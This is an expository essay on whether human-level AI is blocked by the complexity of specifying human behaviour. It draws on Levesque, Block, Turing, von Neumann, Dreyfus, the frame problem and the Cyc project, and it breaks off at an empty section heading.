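# Whether human-level AI needs a specification of human behaviour too complex to achieve, and how definitions of AGI change the answer

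## The question and three ways to measure a specification

Human-level artificial intelligence is the goal of building a machine that matches people across the whole range of what they do with their minds, rather than in one narrow line of work. It often goes by the name artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a term with several competing definitions. Much of the debate about it concerns when such a machine might arrive and what it might do. A more basic dispute is whether anyone can build one at all, and one family of arguments for "no" starts from the complexity of human behaviour. People bargain, flirt, do their taxes, change the subject and forget their keys, and what counts as a reasonable thing to do shifts with every change of circumstance. Put in steps, the argument runs:

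1. A machine with human-level intelligence must reproduce human behaviour.
2. To reproduce human behaviour, its builders need a specification of that behaviour, whether they write it out, model it or have the machine learn it.
3. The specification is too complex for anyone to obtain.
4. So human-level AI is out of reach.

Anyone who accepts the first three steps has to accept the fourth. But "reproduce" in step 1 and "too complex" in step 3 each have more than one meaning, and the argument is much stronger on some readings than on others.

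### What a specification contains

A behavioural specification is a statement, in any form, of which behaviours are acceptable in each situation a system may meet. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024), which claims to prove that learning human-like behaviour from data is infeasible, gives a formal version. It starts with a set S of situations and a set B of behaviours. Each situation s has a subset B_s of B, containing the behaviours that would be appropriate, meaning human-like, in that situation. The specification is the mapping from every s to its B_s. A situation-behaviour pair is one situation together with one thing a person did, or might do, in it.

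The mapping assigns each situation a set of actions because people usually have more than one acceptable thing to do. When a stranger asks for the time, acceptable responses include telling it, holding up a phone and apologising for having no watch, but not reciting the alphabet. The description of a situation must also include whatever affects the answer, such as the date, the place and what the two speakers said a minute ago. If n binary digits describe each situation, there are 2^n possible situations, and each additional digit doubles the number.

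The complexity of such a mapping can be measured in at least three ways. Table size is the number of entries in a look-up table that lists the response to each possible situation. Program length, also called description length or Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces the same responses. Search effort is the time and data needed to find such a program. The same behaviour can score very high on one measure and very low on another.

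### Addition by table and by rule

Addition shows how much table size and program length can differ. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), the computer scientist Hector Levesque imagined a room containing a person who does not know how to add. People outside pass in a sheet with twenty ten-digit numbers, and the person has to hand back the sum.

One way to manage this is with a very large book, which he calls Book A. It has ten billion chapters, one for each possible first number. Each chapter has ten billion sections, one for each possible second number, and so on for all twenty numbers. The person turns to the right chapter, section and subsection, and copies out the number printed there. The book needs (10^10)^20, or 10^200, entries. Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10^100, so each atom would have to store 10^100 answers. (The more usual estimate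 is nearer 10^80 atoms, which would raise that to 10^120 answers each.) A partial table doesn't help either. With 10^20 entries, roughly the most he thought anyone could store at the time, the chance that it includes a random sheet of numbers is one in 10^180.

Book B does the same job with four short procedures. The first looks up the sum of any two digits in a ten-by-ten table. The second uses that table three times to add a single digit to a three-digit number. The third repeats this down a column of twenty digits. The fourth takes the ten columns from right to left, writes down the last digit of each column's total and carries the other two digits into the next column. A column's total, including the carry, never exceeds 199, so three digits are always enough. Book B is the length of a pamphlet, or a line or two in a modern programming language.

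Some books fall in between. A person could add in two-digit blocks, with a table of 10,000 entries, or use a device that stores the sums of all 10^20 pairs of ten-digit numbers. In binary, four entries are enough. All of these methods produce the same behaviour, but they differ in how much is stored in memory and how much is worked out by rule.

Levesque used this example to challenge the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a book. He wanted to show that no feasible book could produce the sums without the person really adding. The example also refutes one version of step 3. An astronomical number of situations that people may meet is not enough to show that their behaviour can't be specified, since the same argument would rule out the pocket calculator.

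But addition is very unusual in that somebody found a rule for it. Most large tables have no short program that produces them, as a count shows. Suppose each situation is a string of 20 binary digits and the response is yes or no. There are 1,048,576 situations, so there are 2^1,048,576 ways to fill in the table. There are fewer than 2^1,000,000 programs shorter than a million binary digits, and each produces at most one table. Fewer than one table in 2^48,000 can therefore have a program even five per cent shorter than itself.

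One reason to think human behaviour is unusual in the same way is that people produce it with a brain of limited size. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that if cognition is a form of computation, then some algorithm generates what people do, and that algorithm is itself a specification. They also set an upper limit, K, on the length of the program that an engineer may use. Someone who denies that cognition is computation can reject this point, but the disagreement is then about the nature of the mind, and counting situations doesn't help settle it.

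### A machine that converses from a table

The philosopher Ned Block worked out the look-up table for conversation in 1981, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. He used the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block considers every string of sentences that a typist could type in an hour. The number is huge but finite. A team of programmers keeps the strings in which one party's contributions make sense from start to finish, and the machine stores these strings. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored strings that begin with it, picks one at random and prints that string's second sentence. The judge replies, the machine looks for strings that begin with all three sentences, and so on until the hour is up.

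To calculate the size of the table, Block starts with the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10^30 grammatical twenty-word sentences. He supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10^15 of them are meaningful, and assumes a hundred sentences per hour. This gives 10^1500 strings, vastly more than the addition table has entries. Storing shared openings only once, in a branching tree, greatly reduces the space needed, but he concedes that such methods only delay the combinatorial explosion.

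So a complete specification of an hour's sensible conversation exists, in the sense that any finite list exists. Block extends the point to the rest of behaviour by arguing that if sensory input is rounded off finely enough, only finitely many sequences of stimuli can occur in a given time. This answers the claim that behaviour can't be specified because it is endless, at least for any limited period. It doesn't show that anyone could build the table. Levesque complains that the phrase "sufficiently large" hides the possibility of "impossibly large", and he is plainly right about the engineering.

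Block meant the machine to refute a view of intelligence, not to be built. On that view, being intelligent is just having the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever comes. Block's machine has that capacity and, he says, "the intelligence of a toaster", since a programmer thought of every clever remark it prints beforehand. He needs only a logically possible machine to refute a definition, so its size does not affect his argument. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, disputes his conclusion and holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner workings, reveals its lack of intelligence. This dispute does not affect the complexity argument, because the argument's four steps concern whether a machine can produce the behaviour, not whether it would count as intelligent for doing so.

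### The cost of finding the program

A program can be short and still be practically impossible to find. Cryptographers design such programs on purpose. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) cites the cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody knows a practical way to recover it, as something that could generate unlearnable data. Even with a secret key of 128 binary digits added, the whole program fits on a few pages, and anyone with the key can run it in an instant. Someone who sees only its inputs and outputs has, as far as anyone knows, no method much better than trying the roughly 3 × 10^38 possible keys. The program's table size is therefore vast and its length is tiny, but the search for it is impractically long.

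Computer scientists call a problem intractable if a method for solving it exists in principle but needs resources that grow faster than any polynomial in the problem's size n (such as n^2 or n^3). For a problem of size 100, a computer that does a billion steps a second would finish a method that needs n^3 steps in a thousandth of a second, but would take about 40 trillion years to finish one that needs 2^n steps. With the second method, a computer twice as fast could only handle a problem of size 101 in the same time, so more hardware helps very little with an intractable problem.

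A program can be intractable to run or intractable to find. Cognitive scientists generally assume that human thinking is tractable. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* explains that a process needing millions of years and more particles than the universe holds is not a plausible account of human thought. Van Rooij and colleagues allow for this assumption. In their argument, the program for human behaviour may be compact and quick to run, and all the difficulty lies in finding it. So if a specification is measured by how hard it is to find, the pocket calculator and finite brain examples do not refute step 3.

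To show that a problem is intractable, researchers usually show that it is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which you can check a proposed solution quickly, even if finding one seems to take very long. An example is planning a party whose guest list must meet hundreds of conditions such as "Ann comes, or Ben stays away, or Carol comes". You can quickly check a given list, but finding one that meets every condition may take much longer. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a fast method for one would give a fast method for all of NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe none exists, though this remains unproved.

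NP-hardness concerns the hardest instances of a problem and does not imply that any particular instance is hard. The general guest list problem, which logicians call satisfiability, is NP-hard. But if every condition on the list mentions at most two people, the planner can use a quick method that always works. Guerzhoy uses this example, in logicians' terms, to warn against reading too much into a general result. Human behaviour is one particular distribution, meaning one rule for how probable each situation-behaviour pair is. A proof that learning is hard for some distributions leaves open whether it is hard for this one.

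### Behaving as people do, or performing as well as they do

The other ambiguous word was "reproduce". Block's programmers could aim for sensible replies, or they could try to work out exactly what a particular person, Aunt Bertha, would say, which he thought might require a psychological theory of her. He did not think the difference mattered to his argument, but it matters a great deal to the complexity argument. A human-like standard requires the machine to behave as humans do, including their errors and habits, while a task standard requires it to do stated tasks as well as humans, by any means.

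A chess program can be built to find the best move or to predict the move a human will play. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) tested how well various programs do the second. It used games from the website Lichess, sorted by the players' ratings, and measured how often each program chose the move the person had made. Stockfish, then the reigning computer champion, did so 33 to 41 per cent of the time. Limiting how many moves ahead it searched made it weaker but not more human, so a program can lose as often as a club player does while playing quite differently. Every weakened version still matched strong players better than weak ones, and the best predictor of even fairly weak players was close to the strongest Stockfish available.

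Their own program, Maia, learned from human games instead, 12 million for each of nine skill bands, and chose its moves without searching ahead. It matched people's moves a little over half the time, and each version did best on players near the level it had trained on. According to *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024), the version for players rated 1100 imitates people at roughly the 20th percentile of skill. That version is a poor chess program by the task standard but better than the champion by the human-like standard.

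The rules of chess and the definition of checkmate are enough to specify success for a program that wins, so its builders don't have to say which moves are acceptable along the way. No specification that short is available for a program that plays like a person, so its builders rely on records of what people did. Playing like a person also involves more than choosing moves. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) extends the imitation to how long players think and when they resign, which its authors believed no earlier engine had modelled. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) has since claimed a 25 per cent improvement over Maia in predicting players' moves.

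Step 1 of the argument is true by definition on the human-like standard. On the task standard it needs a defence, because Stockfish chooses different moves from people most of the time and still beats them. Van Rooij and colleagues group the two standards together as "human(-like or -level)" cognition, although their formal problem requires behaviour like that of humans. They would reasonably reject chess as a fair sample of human tasks. People can also work out why an opponent left angrily, or write a novel. These tasks have no equivalent of checkmate, and it is much less obvious how to define success at them without describing what people do.

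## Von Neumann and Turing on describing human behaviour, 1948 to 1951

The designers of the first electronic computers were already asking how much of human behaviour anyone can describe. In September 1948 the mathematician John von Neumann gave a lecture in Pasadena, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, which was published in 1951. In it he discussed a common claim that the human nervous system does things too complicated for any ordinary mechanism. He thought a recent theorem had refuted this claim in its usual form, but he also explained how the difficulty might return.

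### From a description to a network

McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Pitts, a young logician, proved the theorem in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943). They modelled the nerve cell as a simple device that either fires or doesn't. It fires when enough of its ordinary inputs are active and none of its inhibitory inputs is, and its signal reaches the next device one time step later. A device with two ordinary inputs works as an "and" if it needs both to be active, and as an "or" if it needs only one. An inhibitory input supplies "not". Anyone who can write a rule with these words can therefore translate it into wiring piece by piece.

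Their example was an illusion. If a cold object touches your skin for a moment you feel heat, but if it stays there you feel only cold. They wrote one rule for each sensation:

- The "heat" neuron fires if the heat receptor fired one step ago, or if the cold receptor fired three steps ago but not two steps ago.
- The "cold" neuron fires if the cold receptor fired on both of the last two steps.

From these they built the network. But under the first rule as written, the network also signals heat just after a long spell of cold ends, which their verbal description doesn't allow for. Requiring the cold receptor to have been silent four steps ago would fix this. The theorem guarantees a network that follows the rules, whether or not the rules capture the intended behaviour.

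McCulloch and Pitts claimed their result only for logical expressions that meet certain conditions. No network can respond to inputs that haven't arrived yet, and a network without an external memory can do less than a computer with an unlimited tape. Von Neumann stated the result more broadly, saying that a suitable finite network can do anything that someone can put "completely and unambiguously" into words. This is looser than the original result. One sentence can describe the task of checking that every opening bracket in a text has a closing partner, but no fixed network can do this for texts of every length, because it would have to keep count of an unlimited number of open brackets. The difference matters little for describing human behaviour, since people have limited memories too.

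He called the converse obvious, as anyone can describe a finite network by listing its parts and connections. So the behaviours that somebody could describe completely are exactly those that some network could produce. This is a problem for a critic who describes a human ability exactly and says that no machine could have it, because the exact description is enough to build the machine.

Two questions remained. Would the network be of a practical size? And can every kind of behaviour that exists really be put into words?

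### Describing a triangle

Von Neumann had no doubt that any single piece of behaviour could be described. The description might be long, but he thought that calling it impossible was a form of "logical mysticism". He was much less sure that behaviour as a whole could be described, and triangles were his example. It is easy to describe how an organism might recognise any two straight-sided triangles as the same kind of thing. But people also recognise triangles with curved sides, triangles with gaps in their outlines, and triangles suggested only by shading the inside. Each addition makes the description longer, and he suspected that a full catalogue would have unclear boundaries however long it became.

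Recognising triangles is a small part of recognising that shapes are alike, which is itself a tiny part of visual analogy in general. Von Neumann saw no basis for saying whether a definition of visual analogy would need thousands of volumes, millions, or an impractical number. He suggested that the simplest way to define it might be to describe the connections of the visual part of the brain, and that a description in words or logical symbols might be longer and more tangled than the connections themselves.

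If he was right, the theorem doesn't help with vision, because it turns descriptions into networks, and here the shortest description is already a network. Nobody could find that network by thinking about what makes something look like a triangle. They would have to copy a brain or get the network by some process that doesn't use a description in words.

It would also be very long. Von Neumann put the number of neurons in the central nervous system at about 10^10, so it takes 34 binary digits to identify one of them. If, for illustration, each neuron connects to a thousand others, a list of all the connections would need about 3 × 10^14 digits. That number is finite, and the object the list describes fits inside a skull. His conjecture therefore counts against building the machine by writing down the rules, but leaves open whether someone could build it another way. The conjecture also concerns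 what *people* see as alike, so a machine that only has to sort parcels by shape could use a cruder definition.

Von Neumann offered this as a possibility, in phrases such as "not at all certain" and "perfectly possible". He was right to be cautious, because to establish it he would have had to show that no shorter description exists, and he complained in the same lecture that there was no proper mathematical theory of automata. He did say that "some results in modern logic" tended to support the idea, but he didn't name them. Mathematicians defined the length of the shortest description only in the 1960s, and they then proved that no general procedure can calculate it. Even someone with the complete wiring diagram would therefore have no sure way to confirm that no shorter description exists.

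After the lecture, the physiologist Ralph Gerard asked von Neumann whether there was a catch in the condition about putting things into words. Von Neumann replied that someone could quite likely describe the outwardly visible functions of the nervous system in perhaps 10 or 20 years, but that a network drawn up from this description might be too large to fit into the physical universe, rather like the addition book with ten billion chapters. In the lecture, he had suggested that the description itself might be impractically long. He didn't explain how the two views fitted together, and both were guesses about sizes that nobody could measure.

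### The imitation game

Two years after the lecture, Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with an unseen man and woman and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asks whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Later in the paper he gives the woman's part to a man, which is closer to what people now call the Turing test.

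Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. Researchers have since tested this forecast with language models. Turing admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature". Jack Copeland reports in an introduction to Turing's paper that Turing's friend Robin Gandy thought the paper was meant more as propaganda than as a penetrating contribution to philosophy.

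The game sets a human-like standard. Turing assumed that the machine's best strategy was to give the answers a man would naturally give, including bad ones. It would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic so that its accuracy didn't give it away. One of his sample exchanges seems to include such a mistake, though he doesn't point it out. When asked to add 34957 and 70764, the player waits about 30 seconds and answers 105621, which is 100 too low.

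But to pass for a person, a machine only needs replies that fall within the range of what people say, about as often as people say them. It doesn't have to predict what any particular person would say. Turing made this point with a differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities and so gives slightly inexact results. A digital computer couldn't predict the analyser's exact answers, but it could give the right sort of answer. Asked for the value of pi, it might choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06. An interrogator would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

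Turing also considered the objection that the game is unfair to machines. A man pretending to be a computer would do very badly, and a machine might similarly fail the game because it thinks in a way quite unlike a man's. Turing called this "a very strong" objection, but replied that it needn't trouble anyone if a machine can in fact be made to play well. Success in the game is therefore good evidence of intelligence, while failure is only weak evidence against it. A proof that no machine could imitate people would not prove that no machine could think, or that none could match people at their work.

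### Rules of conduct and laws of behaviour

The eighth of the nine objections Turing answered, which he called the argument from informality of behaviour, is the closest to the complexity argument. Its premise is that nobody can write rules for what a person should do in every conceivable situation. For example, a driver stops at a red light and goes at a green one, but a fault could make both light up together. Stopping is probably safest, but it could cause difficulty later. Turing agreed that rules to cover every eventuality appear to be impossible, even for traffic lights.

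Turing disagreed with the conclusion people drew from this. As he reconstructed it, their argument was that a man who ran his life by a fixed set of rules of conduct would be a mere machine, but there are no such rules, so men are not machines. This has the same form as "If Rex is a poodle, he is a dog. He is not a poodle, so he is not a dog." Turing called the mistake an undistributed middle, a term from traditional syllogistic logic. Logicians today would usually call it denying the antecedent. Having a complete set of such rules might be enough to make someone a machine, but there may be machines without one.

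Turing suspected that the argument seemed better than it was because people confused rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. Rules of conduct are precepts that a person can know about and act on, such as "Stop if you see red lights". Laws of behaviour are laws of nature as they apply to a human body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". The argument's logic is sound if it refers to laws of behaviour instead of rules of conduct. Turing accepted that something is some sort of machine if and only if such laws govern it, so people would not be machines if they had no complete laws of behaviour.

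The premise is now hard to defend, because showing that there are no complete laws of human behaviour is much harder than convincing yourself that there is no complete rule book for living. We can find such laws only by scientific observation, and however many times we failed, we could not justifiably say that we had searched enough.

This is a good answer to the argument that people can't be machines, but it helps less with building one, because an engineer can't use a law that nobody can find, even if it exists.

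### A program that nobody could predict

To support his point about searching, Turing described a small program he had set up on the computer at Manchester. It used 1,000 units of storage and, when given a sixteen-figure number, returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough about the program from these outputs to predict its output for an untried number.

Turing was arguing against the assumption that if laws of behaviour existed, observers would be sure to find them. If that were true of people, it should also be true of a simple machine, and within a reasonable time, for which he allowed a thousand years. At two seconds a reply, an observer could collect about 16 billion replies in that time. There are 10^16 possible sixteen-figure inputs (counting those that begin with zeros), so the observer would have seen replies to fewer than two in every million, and a complete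 table would take over 600 million years to collect.

The program was tiny compared with a table of all its replies. Turing didn't say how large a "unit" was, but the program had to fit inside the Manchester machine, whose whole capacity he put at about 165,000 binary digits. The table would need around 5 × 10^17 digits, about three trillion times as many. As with addition, a short program produces an enormous table, but here someone who sees only part of the table may be unable to work out the program. Turing supported this with a challenge rather than a proof, but the cryptographic functions mentioned earlier are now much better studied examples of the same thing.

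The Manchester program example shows that failing to find the laws of human behaviour is poor evidence that there are none. But if people were as hard to predict from observation as that program, nobody could build an imitation of them just by recording what they did. Human behaviour is probably easier to predict, since people anticipate one another well enough to share a road, but the example doesn't show how much easier.

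A person with access to the Manchester machine could have looked up the program, but students of the brain had no such option in 1948. In the discussion after von Neumann's lecture, McCulloch said he envied von Neumann for having blueprints, when psychiatrists had to deal with "an alien, or enemy's, machine". McCulloch and Pitts had already pointed out in their paper that many different networks can produce the same sample of behaviour. This is a problem for a psychiatrist, who needs to know which network the patient has. An engineer could use any of them, provided that it kept matching people in new situations.

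### Sixty workers for fifty years

Turing thought that the main obstacle to a good player of the imitation game was programming, and he tried to estimate how much would be needed. He had already dismissed the complaint that machines lack the diversity of human behaviour as "just a way of saying" that they lack storage. Estimates of the brain's storage capacity ran from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. He favoured the lower end and believed that only a very small fraction was used for the higher kinds of thinking. He wrote that he would be surprised if the game needed more than 10^9 digits, half the capacity he gave for the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

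At the time, Turing was producing about a thousand digits of program a day. Sixty people working at that rate every day for fifty years would write 1.095 billion digits, just over the target. He noted that this assumed "nothing went into the waste-paper basket". With 300 working days a year, the total would be 900 million.

Turing estimated that the specification would take one person 3,000 years, or everyone in a medium-sized office a full career, which made it a large job but not an impossible one. The weak point is his daily rate, which came from writing programs for tasks he already understood well enough to program. He applied the same rate to everything a person might say in conversation. His estimate covers the time needed to write the digits down, with no separate allowance for working out what they should be.

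The total is also far smaller than the one von Neumann's conjecture suggests. The same sixty workers would need more than 15 million years to write out the illustrative list of 3 × 10^14 digits. But the two men were estimating different things. Turing gave his figure of 10^9 for a game "against a blind man", which left out vision, and he thought that visual impressions probably took up most of the brain's storage. Von Neumann expected description to break down in the case of vision.

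### A machine that goes to school

Turing thought fifty years was too long and wrote that "some more expeditious method seems desirable". He reasoned that an adult mind is the product of its state at birth, its education and its other experience, so he proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped there was so little mechanism that something like it would be easy to program. As a first approximation, he assumed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

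Turing did not expect anyone to find a good child program at the first attempt. The experimenter would have to teach one, see how well it learned, then try another. Turing compared this to evolution, with the program's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations and the experimenter's judgement as natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change to fix it.

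Part of the teaching could use rewards and punishments. The programmer would set up the machine so that a punishment made whatever it had just done less likely to happen again, and a reward made it more likely. Turing had tried this on one such machine and taught it a few things, but he thought his methods too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. He also noted that if a teacher has no other means of communication, the amount of information conveyed can't exceed the total number of rewards and punishments. At one signal per second, conveying 10^9 binary digits would take about 32 years. He therefore wanted the machine to take instructions in some language as well, perhaps a symbolic one.

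Turing wrote that the teacher of such a machine would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it. He answered the objection that a machine changing its own rules is paradoxical by saying that the rules for how it learns stay fixed, while the rules it learns are only temporary. This matters for the second step of the complexity argument, the claim that the builders need a specification of human behaviour. On Turing's plan, the builders write the rules for learning and never see most of the rules the machine learns. The finished machine still has to contain the information, but it gets it through teaching, so no one has to state it in a form that a programmer could use.

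How much work a child machine saves depends on how much a newborn brain already contains, because the programmer has to supply that much before the first lesson. Turing gave no evidence that a child's brain starts out nearly blank, and he acknowledged that opinions might differ about how complex the child machine should be. He also considered building in a complete system of logical inference from the start.

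## Writing human knowledge down by hand, 1956 to the 2020s

Turing wanted to teach a machine what it needed to know, but after the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, where artificial intelligence began as a field, many of the leading researchers wrote the rules by hand. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon built the Logic Theorist, a program that used rules of thumb to search for proofs and proved 38 of 52 theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. In 1957 Simon predicted that computers would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future", and that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

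The RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California, hired the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus to assess this kind of work. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) described a pattern of quick early success followed by a stall. Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960, and five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation with few useful results. Dreyfus also argued that there was a limit in principle, since a few slow years can't establish a permanent one.

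### Dreyfus on relevance

One of Dreyfus's examples was betting on a horse race. Usually the horse's age, jockey and past results are enough to choose a bet. But the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might have just had a fight with the owner, and either fact could decide the race. A program can never finish examining every fact that might matter, but if it leaves some out, it will sometimes miss one that decides the race. Sampling the neglected facts at random doesn't help, because the program would need a complete list to sample from, and nobody can write one. Dreyfus thought people manage because they hold all these possibilities at the edge of awareness, which he called fringe consciousness, without checking them one by one.

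This argument is about how well the machine performs, so it uses a task standard, and the argument is weaker than it looks by that standard. Dreyfus conceded that a program with only the usual facts might do better than an average handicapper (someone who estimates horses' chances). Overlooking the goldenrod would make the program wrong about one race. Human bettors overlook things too, and the program could still come out ahead over a season.

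His regress argument goes deeper. He sketched it in 1965 and developed it in his book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) and its later editions. Suppose a household robot has just taken a cup out of a cupboard, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*. The regress then runs as follows:

1. The robot can't think about everything it knows, so it needs a rule that picks out the relevant facts.
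2. What is relevant depends on the job. If the robot is making tea, it matters that it can now fill the cup. If it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf under the cup is now clear. So the rule has to say "when making tea, consider these facts".
3. To apply this rule, the robot must recognise that the situation calls for making tea. It has to do this from features of its surroundings, and there are too many of those to check as well.
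4. So it needs a second rule, for which features to look at. But that also depends on circumstances, since a kettle means one thing in a kitchen and another in a shop window.
5. Recognising those wider circumstances takes a third rule, and so on without end.

Dreyfus saw that the programmer could stop this regress at some level by telling the machine what is essential and what isn't. But the machine then depends on a choice made in advance, and it may fail in situations the programmer didn't foresee. He thought people avoid this problem because their needs guide them even before they can say what those needs are. For example, someone might feel vaguely dissatisfied, try different things, and find out what was wrong only when one of them relieves the feeling.

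Dreyfus also argued that definitions can be circular. A chess program has to determine when a piece is in danger. That depends on whether another piece defends it, who is ahead and whether a forced checkmate is coming, and working those out involves determining which pieces are in danger. A programmer can keep the definition simple and get crude play, or refine it until the program gets stuck in a loop. Human players, he argued, make the idea of danger only as precise as each move requires.

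### Replies to Dreyfus

The report angered many AI researchers. Seymour Papert, a mathematician and AI researcher, replied in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies* (1968). He made fun of a claim Dreyfus had made after the report, that a computer-controlled arm could not be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott gave a more useful reply in 1987. He pointed out that people, such as novice chess players, also fail to foresee the results of their actions, even when they have all the information they need. A machine could therefore use rules of thumb that stop the search early and are sometimes wrong. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that this doesn't explain where the search should stop, which was the original question. Fodor was right that McDermott didn't supply the rule, but the reply does lower the standard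 the rule has to meet. It can sometimes miss what is relevant, as long as it fails no more often than people do.

Turing's distinction between rules of conduct and laws of behaviour suggests another reply. The regress affects only rules that something has to interpret before it can use them. A thermostat doesn't need a second rule for when to apply its first, because its construction makes it respond to temperature. If relevance works like this in people, the regress ends in the workings of the brain. Dreyfus could have accepted that, because he was not claiming that no machine could be intelligent. He wrote that progress on everyday intelligence would need computers "of an entirely different sort", and that the only existing prototype was the human brain.

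Dreyfus's claim was about digital computers, and in that broad form it has not held up. He divided intelligent activities into four groups and called one of them "totally intractable" for digital computers. That group included translating natural language, solving riddles and recognising distorted patterns, all of which digital computers now do. IBM's Deep Blue also beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It used fixed scoring rules of the kind Dreyfus expected to produce crude play, but made up for this by examining about 200 million positions a second.

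But the programs that now translate well learned from examples, without being given a list of facts and a rule for choosing among them. Their success therefore does not refute Dreyfus's narrower claim that programmers could not write down the human sense of relevance. That is the claim that matters for the complexity argument.

### The frame problem

In 1969 the AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a difficulty that sounds like Dreyfus's but was originally much narrower. They were using logic to work out what happens when a machine acts. Suppose a robot paints a red box blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. The programmer has written one rule that painting an object gives it the new colour, and another that moving an object gives it the new position. It follows from these rules that the box is in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because neither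 rule guarantees that an object keeps its colour when it is moved.

The obvious remedy is to add a statement that moving a thing leaves its colour as it was, and another that painting a thing leaves it where it was. Logicians call these frame axioms. This is easy with two actions and two kinds of fact, but 10 actions and 100 facts make 1,000 pairs of an action and a fact. If each action changes two facts, the programmer writes 20 statements about what changes and 980 about what doesn't. With 1,000 actions and a million facts, there would be up to a billion statements.

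People don't learn a billion such statements. They assume that things stay as they are unless something changes them. If a logic could express this assumption as one general rule, that rule would replace the 980 frame axioms, and the programmer would need 21 statements in all. The rules for adding replace Levesque's ten billion chapters of sums in the same way.

Writing that one rule proved hard, because in ordinary logic a new fact can never cancel an old conclusion. The rule that things stay as they are has to allow for exceptions nobody has thought of, such as moving the box into a vat of paint. Researchers invented logics in which a conclusion holds only until there is evidence against it, but these had problems too. In 1987 Steve Hanks and McDermott described a case in which someone loads a gun, waits and then fires it at a man. The formal rules allowed the expected story, in which the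 man dies, but also one in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait and he lives, because both stories contain equally few unexplained changes. Logicians have since found ways to deal with this and most of the other complications, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the technical problem "more-or-less solved".

Deciding which facts are relevant is a separate problem. If the cup that the robot took out of the cupboard held a spoon, the spoon has moved too. A robot that updates only the facts connected with its goal saves much work, but it may still have the spoon recorded as being in the cupboard. It needs some way to tell when it has considered every consequence that matters, a difficulty Fodor called "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

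Philosophers began calling this the frame problem too. Lormand (1998) complains in *Frame Problem* that their objections to computer models of the mind are "merely superficially related" to the original frame problem. Because of the shared name, someone who hears that logicians have solved the frame problem may think they have answered Dreyfus, when they have only found a short way to say that most things stay the same.

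### Lenat's plan for common sense

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, agreed with Dreyfus that programs lacked everyday knowledge, but he thought people could write it down. He had built two programs that found interesting ideas in mathematics and other fields, but both ran out of new ideas after a while. He concluded that people don't get stuck like this because they have a huge stock of common sense. In 1984, at a research consortium in Texas, he began a project called Cyc to give a computer the same knowledge.

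Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, argues that a program needs some common sense before it can learn more by reading. His example is the sentence "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence". Readers know that "they" means the police, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators. A program needs some knowledge of police and demonstrators to tell the difference. Lenat planned to "prime the pump" with about a million handwritten statements. Under this plan, the system would have enough knowledge from the mid-1990s to learn the rest from books and conversation, and it would eventually run its own experiments.

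Lenat's estimates of the work grew as it went on. His 1985 plan was to encode about 30,000 encyclopedia articles in roughly 150 person-years. A year later he thought Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice that. The team also found that encyclopedias were the wrong source, because they leave out what every reader already knows, which was the knowledge Cyc lacked. Around 1991 Lenat expected that once Cyc had about 10 million facts, it would be easier to add more by having it read text than by entering them by hand. By 2001 he was predicting that Cyc would have 100 million by 2007, about as many as he thought a typical person knows.

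By 1995 the team had spent 100 person-years entering about a million statements by hand, using about 100,000 basic concepts. In *Cyc*, a 2025 obituary for the project, Liu puts the final total at 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years. That amount of labour is two-thirds of the 3,000 person-years Turing had estimated it would take to write a program that could play the imitation game.

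### Assertions and contexts

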